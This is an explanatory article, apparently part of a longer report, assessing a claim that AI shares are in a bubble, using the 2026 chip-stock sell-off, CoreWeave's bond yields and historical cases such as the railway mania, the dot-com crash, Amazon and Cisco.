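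The stock market is more concentrated in a few companies than it was in 2000, so a fall in AI shares hurts anyone with an ordinary index fund. On 22 October the S&P 500 lost 1.2 per cent even though more American shares rose than fell. Concentration increases the damage a bubble could do, but it is not evidence of one, because the biggest companies may also be earning the biggest profits.

Profits are clearly better than in 2000, when many internet companies had none and some had hardly any sales. The largest buyers of chips are also richer than the telecoms companies that overbuilt then. Debt is the exception, at least among smaller companies that rent out chips. Their bonds showed some of the clearest signs of distress in October.

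### The autumn sell-off

The table gives the chip index at the close on some of the main dates. The 20 November figure is the estimate above.

| Date | Chip index | Below the June record |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 14,635 | – |
| 6 October | 13,218 | 10% |
| 16 October | 11,137 | 24% |
| 30 October | 10,689 | 27% |
| 13 November | 10,146 | 31% |
| 20 November | about 8,400 | 43% |
| 30 November | 9,439 | 36% |
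| 4 December | 9,362 | 36% |

Chip shares had already fallen by more than 20 per cent in July and partly recovered. From 6 October the PHLX Semiconductor Index fell for eight sessions in a row, losing 15.7 per cent by 16 October. Reuters called it the longest losing run since October 2008, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). The S&P 500, which tracks the wider market, was only 1.6 per cent lower on 19 October than on 6 October.

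In the same days investors sold the bonds of the chip-rental company CoreWeave, which owed $35.6 billion at the end of June. Some bonds it issued in June at a yield of 9.675 per cent were yielding about 15 per cent by mid-October (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). A bond's yield rises when its price falls. If a five-year bond pays $9.675 a year on each $100 borrowed, its price has to drop to about $82 for a new buyer to earn 15 per cent a year.

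One CoreWeave bond briefly yielded more than 16 per cent, and the company's shares lost over a quarter of their value in five trading days, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026). The average yield on risky company bonds that week was 8.41 per cent, the highest in 18 months. That was still far below CoreWeave's, so lenders were worried about CoreWeave in particular. Craig Manchuck, a portfolio manager quoted in MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026), called the company a "bellwether for AI sentiment".

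Griffin gave his interview on 20 October, after the longest run of falls had ended. The index rose slightly, from 11,316 at the close on the day before he spoke to about 11,500 at the close on the day after, so his remark did not set off an immediate drop.

The index then lost 6.7 per cent on 22 October. EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026) attributes the fall to doubts about whether heavy spending on AI will pay off, and does not mention Griffin. Meta had just raised the lower end of its 2026 capital spending forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion, and said that its AI projects would take longer to pay back than its main business. Some investors may have found Griffin's warning persuasive, but it was one of many that week. By 27 October the index was back at 11,346 during trading, but it closed the month on 30 October almost 6 per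 cent below that level.

The market was more volatile in November. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November, and voters passed most of the 41 ballot measures to slow construction of new data centres, according to Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. Shares rose the next day, but the chip index fell 12.25 per cent on 5 November. "This is a true panic," said Jay Hatfield of Infrastructure Capital Advisors, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026).

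Nvidia then temporarily lost its chief executive, and the reports about its accounts followed. The index fell another 10.7 per cent on 20 November, the day the S&P 500 closed more than 10 per cent below its record. Three days later, Wall Street had its best session since April 2025, according to the German market report *Wall Street Schluss* (2026), but chip shares lost almost 8 per cent the next day. The index had now fallen by more than 10 per cent in two consecutive months for the first time since 2008.

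The SOX chip index closed just above 10,000 on 3 December and fell 6.4 per cent the next day. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) connects the drop with a Wall Street Journal report about OpenAI. The lab's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20 per cent below its target. After the fall, the index was still 32 per cent higher than at the start of the year.

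### AI doubts, oil and interest rates

Part of the fall in share prices in early October may well have come from oil prices and interest rates rather than worries about AI. *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that American crude oil reached $101.91 a barrel on 14 October, during the war with Iran, and that the yield on ten-year American government bonds was 5.10 per cent the next day. Expensive oil adds to inflation, which makes the Federal Reserve more likely to raise interest rates, and higher rates lower the justified price of shares.

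Oil and interest rates explain much less of the fall in chip shares after 16 October. By 4 December crude oil had dropped to $83.15 and the ten-year yield to 5.02 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Both changes should have helped chip shares, but they lost another 16 per cent. Bond yields fell along with chip shares on several of the worst days, including 22 October, 20 November and 4 December. Yields fell on 4 December partly because of weak employment figures, and probably also because investors were looking for safety.

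Doubts about AI look like the main cause of the losses from late October onwards, because the losses were heavily concentrated in AI. Yields were still high, and traders were almost sure that the Federal Reserve would raise rates again in December, which could have made investors less patient with AI companies in general. But a rate rise affects every company that borrows or has distant profits.

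The news about OpenAI's revenue is directly relevant to Griffin's claim, because it suggests that customers are paying less than investors expected. The troubles at Nvidia are less relevant, because they are partly about one company's management and accounts.

The election result is harder to interpret. If towns and states block data centres, companies will order fewer chips, so chipmakers' shares should be worth less. But owners of data centres that are already running would face less competition and could charge higher rents. Limits on new building would also make a glut of computing power less likely, which is the opposite of what Griffin feared. Investors who sold on 5 November because of the election were responding to political news, so their selling is poor evidence that they had been irrational in June.

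The size of the fall does not show whether there was a bubble either, because a run of bad news could plausibly lower prices by 36 per cent, and so could the end of a bubble. In the earlier example, shares cost 33 times income when investors expected 6 per cent growth. If bad news reduced expected growth to 4.3 per cent, the right price would be about 21 times income, which is 36 per cent lower.

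### Who agrees with Griffin?

Several well-known investors reached a similar view before Griffin did. Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO, called AI a bubble in early 2024. In a CNBC interview in October 2025, the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones compared the market to that of October 1999 and expected a steep final rise before a crash. The chip index roughly tripled between early 2024 and June 2026. Someone who sold chip shares on Grantham's warning would have missed a large gain, even after the autumn's losses. Jones was right at least about the steep rise.

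In October, Sebastian Raedler of Bank of America gave a historical reason for doubt. Forecasts of capital spending by the largest cloud companies had tripled since early 2025, from $330 billion to $1 trillion. Raedler said that most great waves of investment had disappointed investors, even when the technology itself "lived up to expectations". Griffin's argument about transformations and bubbles is very similar, but Raedler's claim is more careful because "most" leaves room for exceptions.

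The International Monetary Fund was more cautious still. In its October report on financial stability, it warned that the prices of AI-related assets could fall if investment or profits disappointed, and that borrowing and concentrated holdings could make the fall worse. That warning could be right even if prices are not too high today.

Michael Antonelli, a market strategist at the investment firm Baird, agrees with part of Griffin's view. On 20 November he said that investors were giving up the idea that AI companies could spend unlimited amounts and keep supporting the stock market. But he did not think the rise in share prices that began in October 2022 was over. An investor could hold both views by expecting chipmakers to fall while other companies do well. Many shares outside technology held their value on the worst days of the autumn.

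Optimists mostly point to profits. S&P 500 companies earned 31 per cent more in the third quarter than a year earlier, and Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for its next quarter, more than analysts had expected. If Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is right that computing power will stay scarce, chipmakers' profits should hold up. According to Gioino, some analysts also saw a benefit in the election result, because limits on construction might deflate a bubble slowly. These analysts have a reason to fear a bubble less, but they accept that there may be one.

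Optimistic short-term forecasts did badly. Chip shares had their worst day of the autumn two days after the midterm elections, when Scott Rubner of Citadel Securities had expected a recovery. But the profits that optimists rely on have so far been real, and a bad month for prices does not refute their argument, which is about the next ten years.

None of this evidence supports the confidence Griffin expressed. "Almost certainly" normally means odds of at least nine in ten. After a rise like that of chip shares, the historical odds of a crash are between 53 and 80 per cent, and a crash can happen without a bubble. Griffin was also speaking in the present tense on 20 October, when chip shares had already fallen by more than a fifth from their June record, so he was calling prices too high after a large part of the fall.

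If he meant only that some of the AI market was in a bubble, his confidence is easier to defend. Chip shares doubled in six months. Lenders to CoreWeave accepted less than 10 per cent a year in June, but wanted 15 per cent for the same risk in October. Anthropic's value depends on growth that few companies have ever sustained.

Whether Nvidia's shares are overpriced depends mostly on how long customers keep buying. A price of $152.55, about 14 times profit, is ordinary if the company keeps earning $10.72 a share, but expensive if orders collapse once the data centres are full.

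## Do bubbles leave behind lasting market leaders?

Bubbles do leave behind lasting market leaders, but buying their shares at the peak has often been a poor investment. Most major new technologies have brought a sharp rise and fall in share prices, though some, such as insulin and the laser, spread without this pattern. Amazon and Cisco both survived the internet crash that began in 2000. Someone who bought Amazon shares at the peak had about 54 times their investment by August 2026, while Cisco's share price took nearly 26 years to recover.

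In October, Griffin said that radical economic change generally comes with a bubble, and that the companies that survive the bubble lead markets for decades. He mentioned the railway age as well as the internet, according to 龙.

### Railways and internet shares

British investors in the 1840s correctly expected railways to transform the country but overestimated what new lines would earn. Promoters said a line would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that most lines cost 50 to 100 per cent more to build than promoters had said, and that the new ones brought in only about £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year.

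The East Anglian Railway was one of the worst cases. Its promoters planned to spend £764,400 and make a yearly profit of £58,506, a return of 7.7 per cent. By the end of 1848 they had spent £1,247,382 on a shorter network than planned, and even in 1855 the railway's revenue was only half the forecast. If it kept the planned share of that revenue as profit, its return was about 2.4 per cent.

The table compares the railway boom with the internet boom. The Nasdaq figures come from Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*.

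| | British railways | American internet shares |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | At least doubled in under three years | Nasdaq up about fivefold, August 1995 to March 2000 |
| Fall | 64%, summer 1845 to end of 1849 | 77%, March 2000 to September 2002 |
| What companies built | Almost three times as much track in 1850 as in 1844 | Long-distance fibre and the first big online businesses |

Fraud was common in the railway boom, but Odlyzko blames the losses mainly on overbuilding. Profits plummeted even at well-run railways, because they too had built branches and bought other lines. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) argues that investors could have known better, because trustworthy figures already showed that demand would fall short. But Gareth Campbell, of Queen's University Belfast, compared railway shares with other shares and concluded that the rise and fall was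 not a bubble in the economic sense.

Britain's railway mania of the 1830s may have encouraged the investors of the 1840s, because those who held on to their shares after the earlier mania eventually did well. Holding on did not work for investors in the 1840s mania.

Internet companies were even harder to value than railways. The online toy shop eToys was once worth $7.7 billion, 35 per cent more than the established chain Toys "R" Us. Its revenue for all of 1999 was about what Toys "R" Us took in a day. eToys closed in March 2001, when its shares were worth nine cents. Adjusted for inflation, the Nasdaq did not regain its 2000 peak until January 2018.

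### Does radical change need a bubble?

*The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of Quinn and Turner's history of bubbles, counts an episode as a bubble if prices at least double in under three years and then at least halve within three years. It also requires a rush of new companies or securities. This definition doesn't address whether investors overpaid. Chip shares had not halved by early December 2026.

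They link only four of the 12 bubbles on their list to new technology: railways in the 1840s, bicycles in the 1890s, cars, radio, aeroplanes and electricity in the 1920s, and the internet in the 1990s. The others include Australian land in the 1880s and Japanese shares and property in the 1980s. Griffin said only that transformations bring bubbles, so these cases don't contradict him. But they mean that a bubble in AI shares would not be evidence that AI will transform the economy.

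Testing Griffin's claim requires a list of technologies, not a list of bubbles. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu, Armstrong and colleagues, 2018) examined 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000. It found statistically significant bubbles after 73 per cent of them, according to the investment research firm Valens Research, so Griffin's "generally" is fair. More radical innovations had bigger bubbles.

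Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 innovations from 1850 to 1970. They found no boom and bust for the laser or polyester, and no speculation in insulin, although it saved the lives of many children. They think a bubble is more likely when nobody knows how companies will make money from the technology, investors can buy shares in companies that depend on it, there is a persuasive story about its future, and many inexperienced people are investing.

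Early electric street lighting, for example, caused a bubble in London but not in Cleveland, Ohio, although both cities used the same system. In Cleveland, a small group of wealthy local businessmen paid for the system and mostly kept their shares, which were hard to trade. In London, almost anyone could buy shares in lighting companies and wait up to two weeks to pay for them. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorized capital in the first five months of 1882, and share prices fell sharply that May.

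So a bubble depends on how people invest as well as what they invest in. AI clearly meets at least the first three conditions, especially since Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

### Can prices crash without anyone being foolish?

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a mathematical model in which shares in a new technology rise and then fall even though everyone is rational, so a crash alone doesn't prove that investors were irrational.

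In the model, a new technology may raise or lower productivity by an unknown amount. Companies first try it on a small scale, and everyone learns from the results. The whole economy then adopts it, permanently, only if

expected productivity gain ≥ cost of switching + allowance for risk

The allowance is larger when people are less certain about the gain or dislike risk more.

A technology's good early results push share prices up because investors expect higher profits. But these results also make it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology. A failure hardly affects an investor with many different shares while few companies use the technology, but it would make everyone poorer at once if everyone used it. Investors therefore demand a higher return for holding the shares, which pushes prices down.

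Suppose investors demand a return of 8 per cent a year and expect profits to grow by 4 per cent. A share is worth 25 times next year's income. Good results raise expected growth to 5 per cent, and the price rises to 33 times income. Then wide adoption becomes likely, and investors demand a return of 10 per cent. The price falls to 20 times income, 40 per cent below its peak, even though investors still expect profits to grow by 5 per cent.

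Nobody in the model can predict the fall. Economists notice the pattern afterwards because they study technologies that succeeded, but investors at the time didn't know which ones would. Across all technologies, including the failures, investors earn a fair return on average.

However, the model's main result may depend on an artificial assumption. Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the model with the original code and its standard settings in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. Prices fell only in a version where the economy has a fixed date for deciding whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the outlook from never adopting it to adopting it immediately, so the risk jumps. If companies can adopt the technology whenever they like, the risk rises smoothly and prices keep climbing.

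The internet crash doesn't fit the model well either. In the model, prices fall while expected profits are still rising, but Gutierrez and Ready found that profitability at Nasdaq companies fell sharply too. The autumn of 2026 looks closer to the model, since chip shares fell while Nvidia's revenue was doubling. But investors had also begun to doubt future revenue, especially at OpenAI, which is a simpler explanation for the fall.

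Griffin's first claim is therefore better supported if "bubble" means only a steep rise and fall. If it means that investors paid too much, each case needs its own evidence that they did.

### Speculation first, wide use later

The economist Carlota Perez sees speculation as a stage in how a technology spreads. In the first phase, installation, investors hoping for quick gains pay for new infrastructure, often more than customers need at the time. A crash follows, and in the second phase, deployment, governments improve the rules and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy. You On AI Encyclopedia's *Railway Mania* describes Britain's canals and railways as the first two examples of her pattern.

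The internet fits this account fairly well. Many telecoms companies went bankrupt, but their unused fibre later carried films and videos for Netflix and YouTube, according to The Daily Star's *There’s no such thing as a ‘good’ bubble*.

Better rules don't automatically follow a crash. After the crash that affected London's street lighting, Parliament, partly under pressure from gas companies, passed a law that slowed the spread of electric lighting. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that London stayed dark well into the 1890s, while Paris and New York were lit.

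Governments in much of Europe planned their railways centrally instead of relying on a bubble. In *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), Quinn says that funding its railways through a bubble left Britain with a "very inefficiently designed rail network", which still causes problems.

An AI crash would probably leave less useful equipment behind than the railway and internet crashes did, because chips become outdated much faster than track or fibre. Data-centre buildings, power connections and research knowledge would last longer.

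### Amazon and Cisco after the crash

Griffin's example of a survivor was Amazon. Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment, also survived but did much less for its shareholders.

| | Amazon | Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | $106.69, December 1999 | $80.06, March 2000 |
| Fall | 95% | About 90% |
| Time to regain the peak | Almost 10 years | Nearly 26 years |
| Price in 2026 compared with the peak | About 54 times (August) | About 1.2 times (November) |
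| Yearly return from the peak, before dividends | About 16% | About 0.7% |

*Amazon Hits New High* (Elfenbein, 2009) gives Amazon's peak and the date of its recovery. Its shares bottomed at $5.51 soon after the attacks of September 2001, according to *Amazon Makes New All-Time High* (Elfenbein, 2010). Amazon split each share into 20 in 2022, so the record of $286.20 in *Amazon Enters $3 Trillion Club as AI, Cloud Growth Power Rally* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) equals $5,724 per pre-split share.

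Cisco's shares took more than 25 years to pass their dot-com peak (Vlastelica and Reinicke, 2025, *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*), which they did on 10 December 2025 (Oninvest, *Cisco shares have hit their highest since the dot-com era*). They were trading at $96.54 on 13 November 2026 (Moadel, 2026, *Cisco Slides 5% Despite Raising AI Outlook to $9 Billion*). American consumer prices had nearly doubled in the 26 years since the peak, so someone who bought then had still lost more than a third of their money's purchasing power, before counting dividends.

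Cisco had record revenue of $15.8 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026, according to *Critical infrastructure for the AI era* (Estrada, 2026). Investors who bought its shares in 2000 still did badly, because they paid more than 100 times its yearly profit. Orders for AI data centres have also contributed a lot to Cisco's recovery, so a fall in AI spending could push its shares back below their old peak.

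Investors who bought Amazon shares in 1999 owe their eventual gains partly to cloud computing, which Amazon began selling in 2006 and which is now its main source of profit. Even an investor who correctly predicted the growth of online shopping would have had little reason to expect that in 1999.

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), an older case like Cisco's, was the leading radio company of the 1920s. Its shares rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 by 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that, even with dividends, the price did not recover until the 1960s. By then RCA was earning most of its money from television.

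### Which companies lead now?

Microsoft, Cisco, Intel, Oracle, IBM and the telephone-equipment maker Lucent were among the most valuable American technology companies in early 2000. Of these, only Microsoft had reached a value of $3 trillion by August 2026. The other companies that had done so were Apple, Alphabet, Nvidia and Amazon, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Amazon nådde milepæl i markedsverdi*. Most of the other leaders of 2000 are still large, but Lucent merged with its French rival Alcatel in 2006.

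All five were operating before the crash, which supports Griffin's point about survivors. But Apple, Amazon and Nvidia were far smaller than the leaders of 2000, and Google, now part of Alphabet, went public only in 2004. Facebook, now Meta, was founded that year and went public in 2012. An investor who bought only the biggest technology companies at the peak would have missed most of the later winners.

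The pattern could repeat with AI. The company that earns the most from AI in 2045 may be one of today's giants, a small company that few investors have noticed, or one not yet founded. Griffin's claim would look right in the first two cases, but it would help today's investors only if they already owned that company's shares.

### The companies people forget

Looking only at companies that lasted makes the past seem more profitable than it was, an error known as survivorship bias. Griffin remembers selling shares in Amazon, which survived, but other online retailers, such as eToys, went bankrupt. Fourteen internet companies bought advertisements at the 2000 Super Bowl, for an average of $2.2 million per 30 seconds. Most had gone bankrupt or been sold by the end of the year, according to the business site Commoncog.

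If someone invests $1,000 in each of ten companies at the peak and nine fail completely, the tenth has to grow tenfold, to $10,000, for the investor to break even. If that takes 20 years, the winner has returned a very good 12 per cent a year, but the investor has earned nothing overall. For the whole investment to earn an ordinary 7 per cent a year over the same period, the winner would have to grow almost 39-fold.

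If the tenth company had been Amazon, bought at its 1999 peak, the $10,000 would have become about $54,000 by August 2026, a return of 6.5 per cent a year even with one of the most successful companies in history. If it had been Cisco, only about $1,200 would have been left in November. Real investors rarely lose everything on nine companies out of ten, but those who remember only Amazon underestimate the losses.

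### Who gains from a bubble?

Society usually gains more from a new technology than the companies that develop it do. According to Harford, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The rest went mostly to consumers. If AI's benefits are divided the same way, it could improve many people's lives and still disappoint its investors. Krugman similarly writes that railways transformed Britain without bringing matching profits to the companies that built them.

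Some economists think this makes bubbles useful. *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth* (Morck, 2021) suggests that companies that keep so little of the benefit will invest too little in new ideas, and that overexcited investors may make up the difference. But a bubble can pay for the wrong things, and people who retrain for a booming industry may lose their jobs when it shrinks. Financial crises followed six of the 12 bubbles on Quinn and Turner's list. The damage tends to be worst when banks have lent heavily against the overpriced assets, so the debts of companies that rent out AI chips matter more to the public than a fall in Nvidia's shares.

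Companies that survive a bubble can benefit from its high share prices. INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018) notes that innovators may be able to raise money on better terms during a bubble. Anthropic received more from its share sale in November than it is due to pay for computing in the year to September 2027. It keeps that money even if its shares later fall, in which case the buyers bear the loss.

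Investors' results depend heavily on when they buy. Amazon first sold shares to the public in May 1997 at $1.50, so people who bought then still had more than three times their money when the price fell to its low of $5.51. Sorescu and colleagues found that shares in innovating companies did better than expected between the start and the end of a bubble, so investors who bought before prices took off could still come out ahead.

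Griffin's optimism is mostly about society and the companies that survive. It applies much less to people who buy at the peak. He wishes he had held on to Amazon, but holding on would not have helped shareholders in eToys, which went bankrupt.

Today's most valuable AI companies are also too big to grow as Amazon did. Amazon was worth only tens of billions of dollars at its 1999 peak, which left it room to grow. If Anthropic's shares rose 54-fold from their early December 2026 price and it issued no new ones, the company would be worth about $119 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year.
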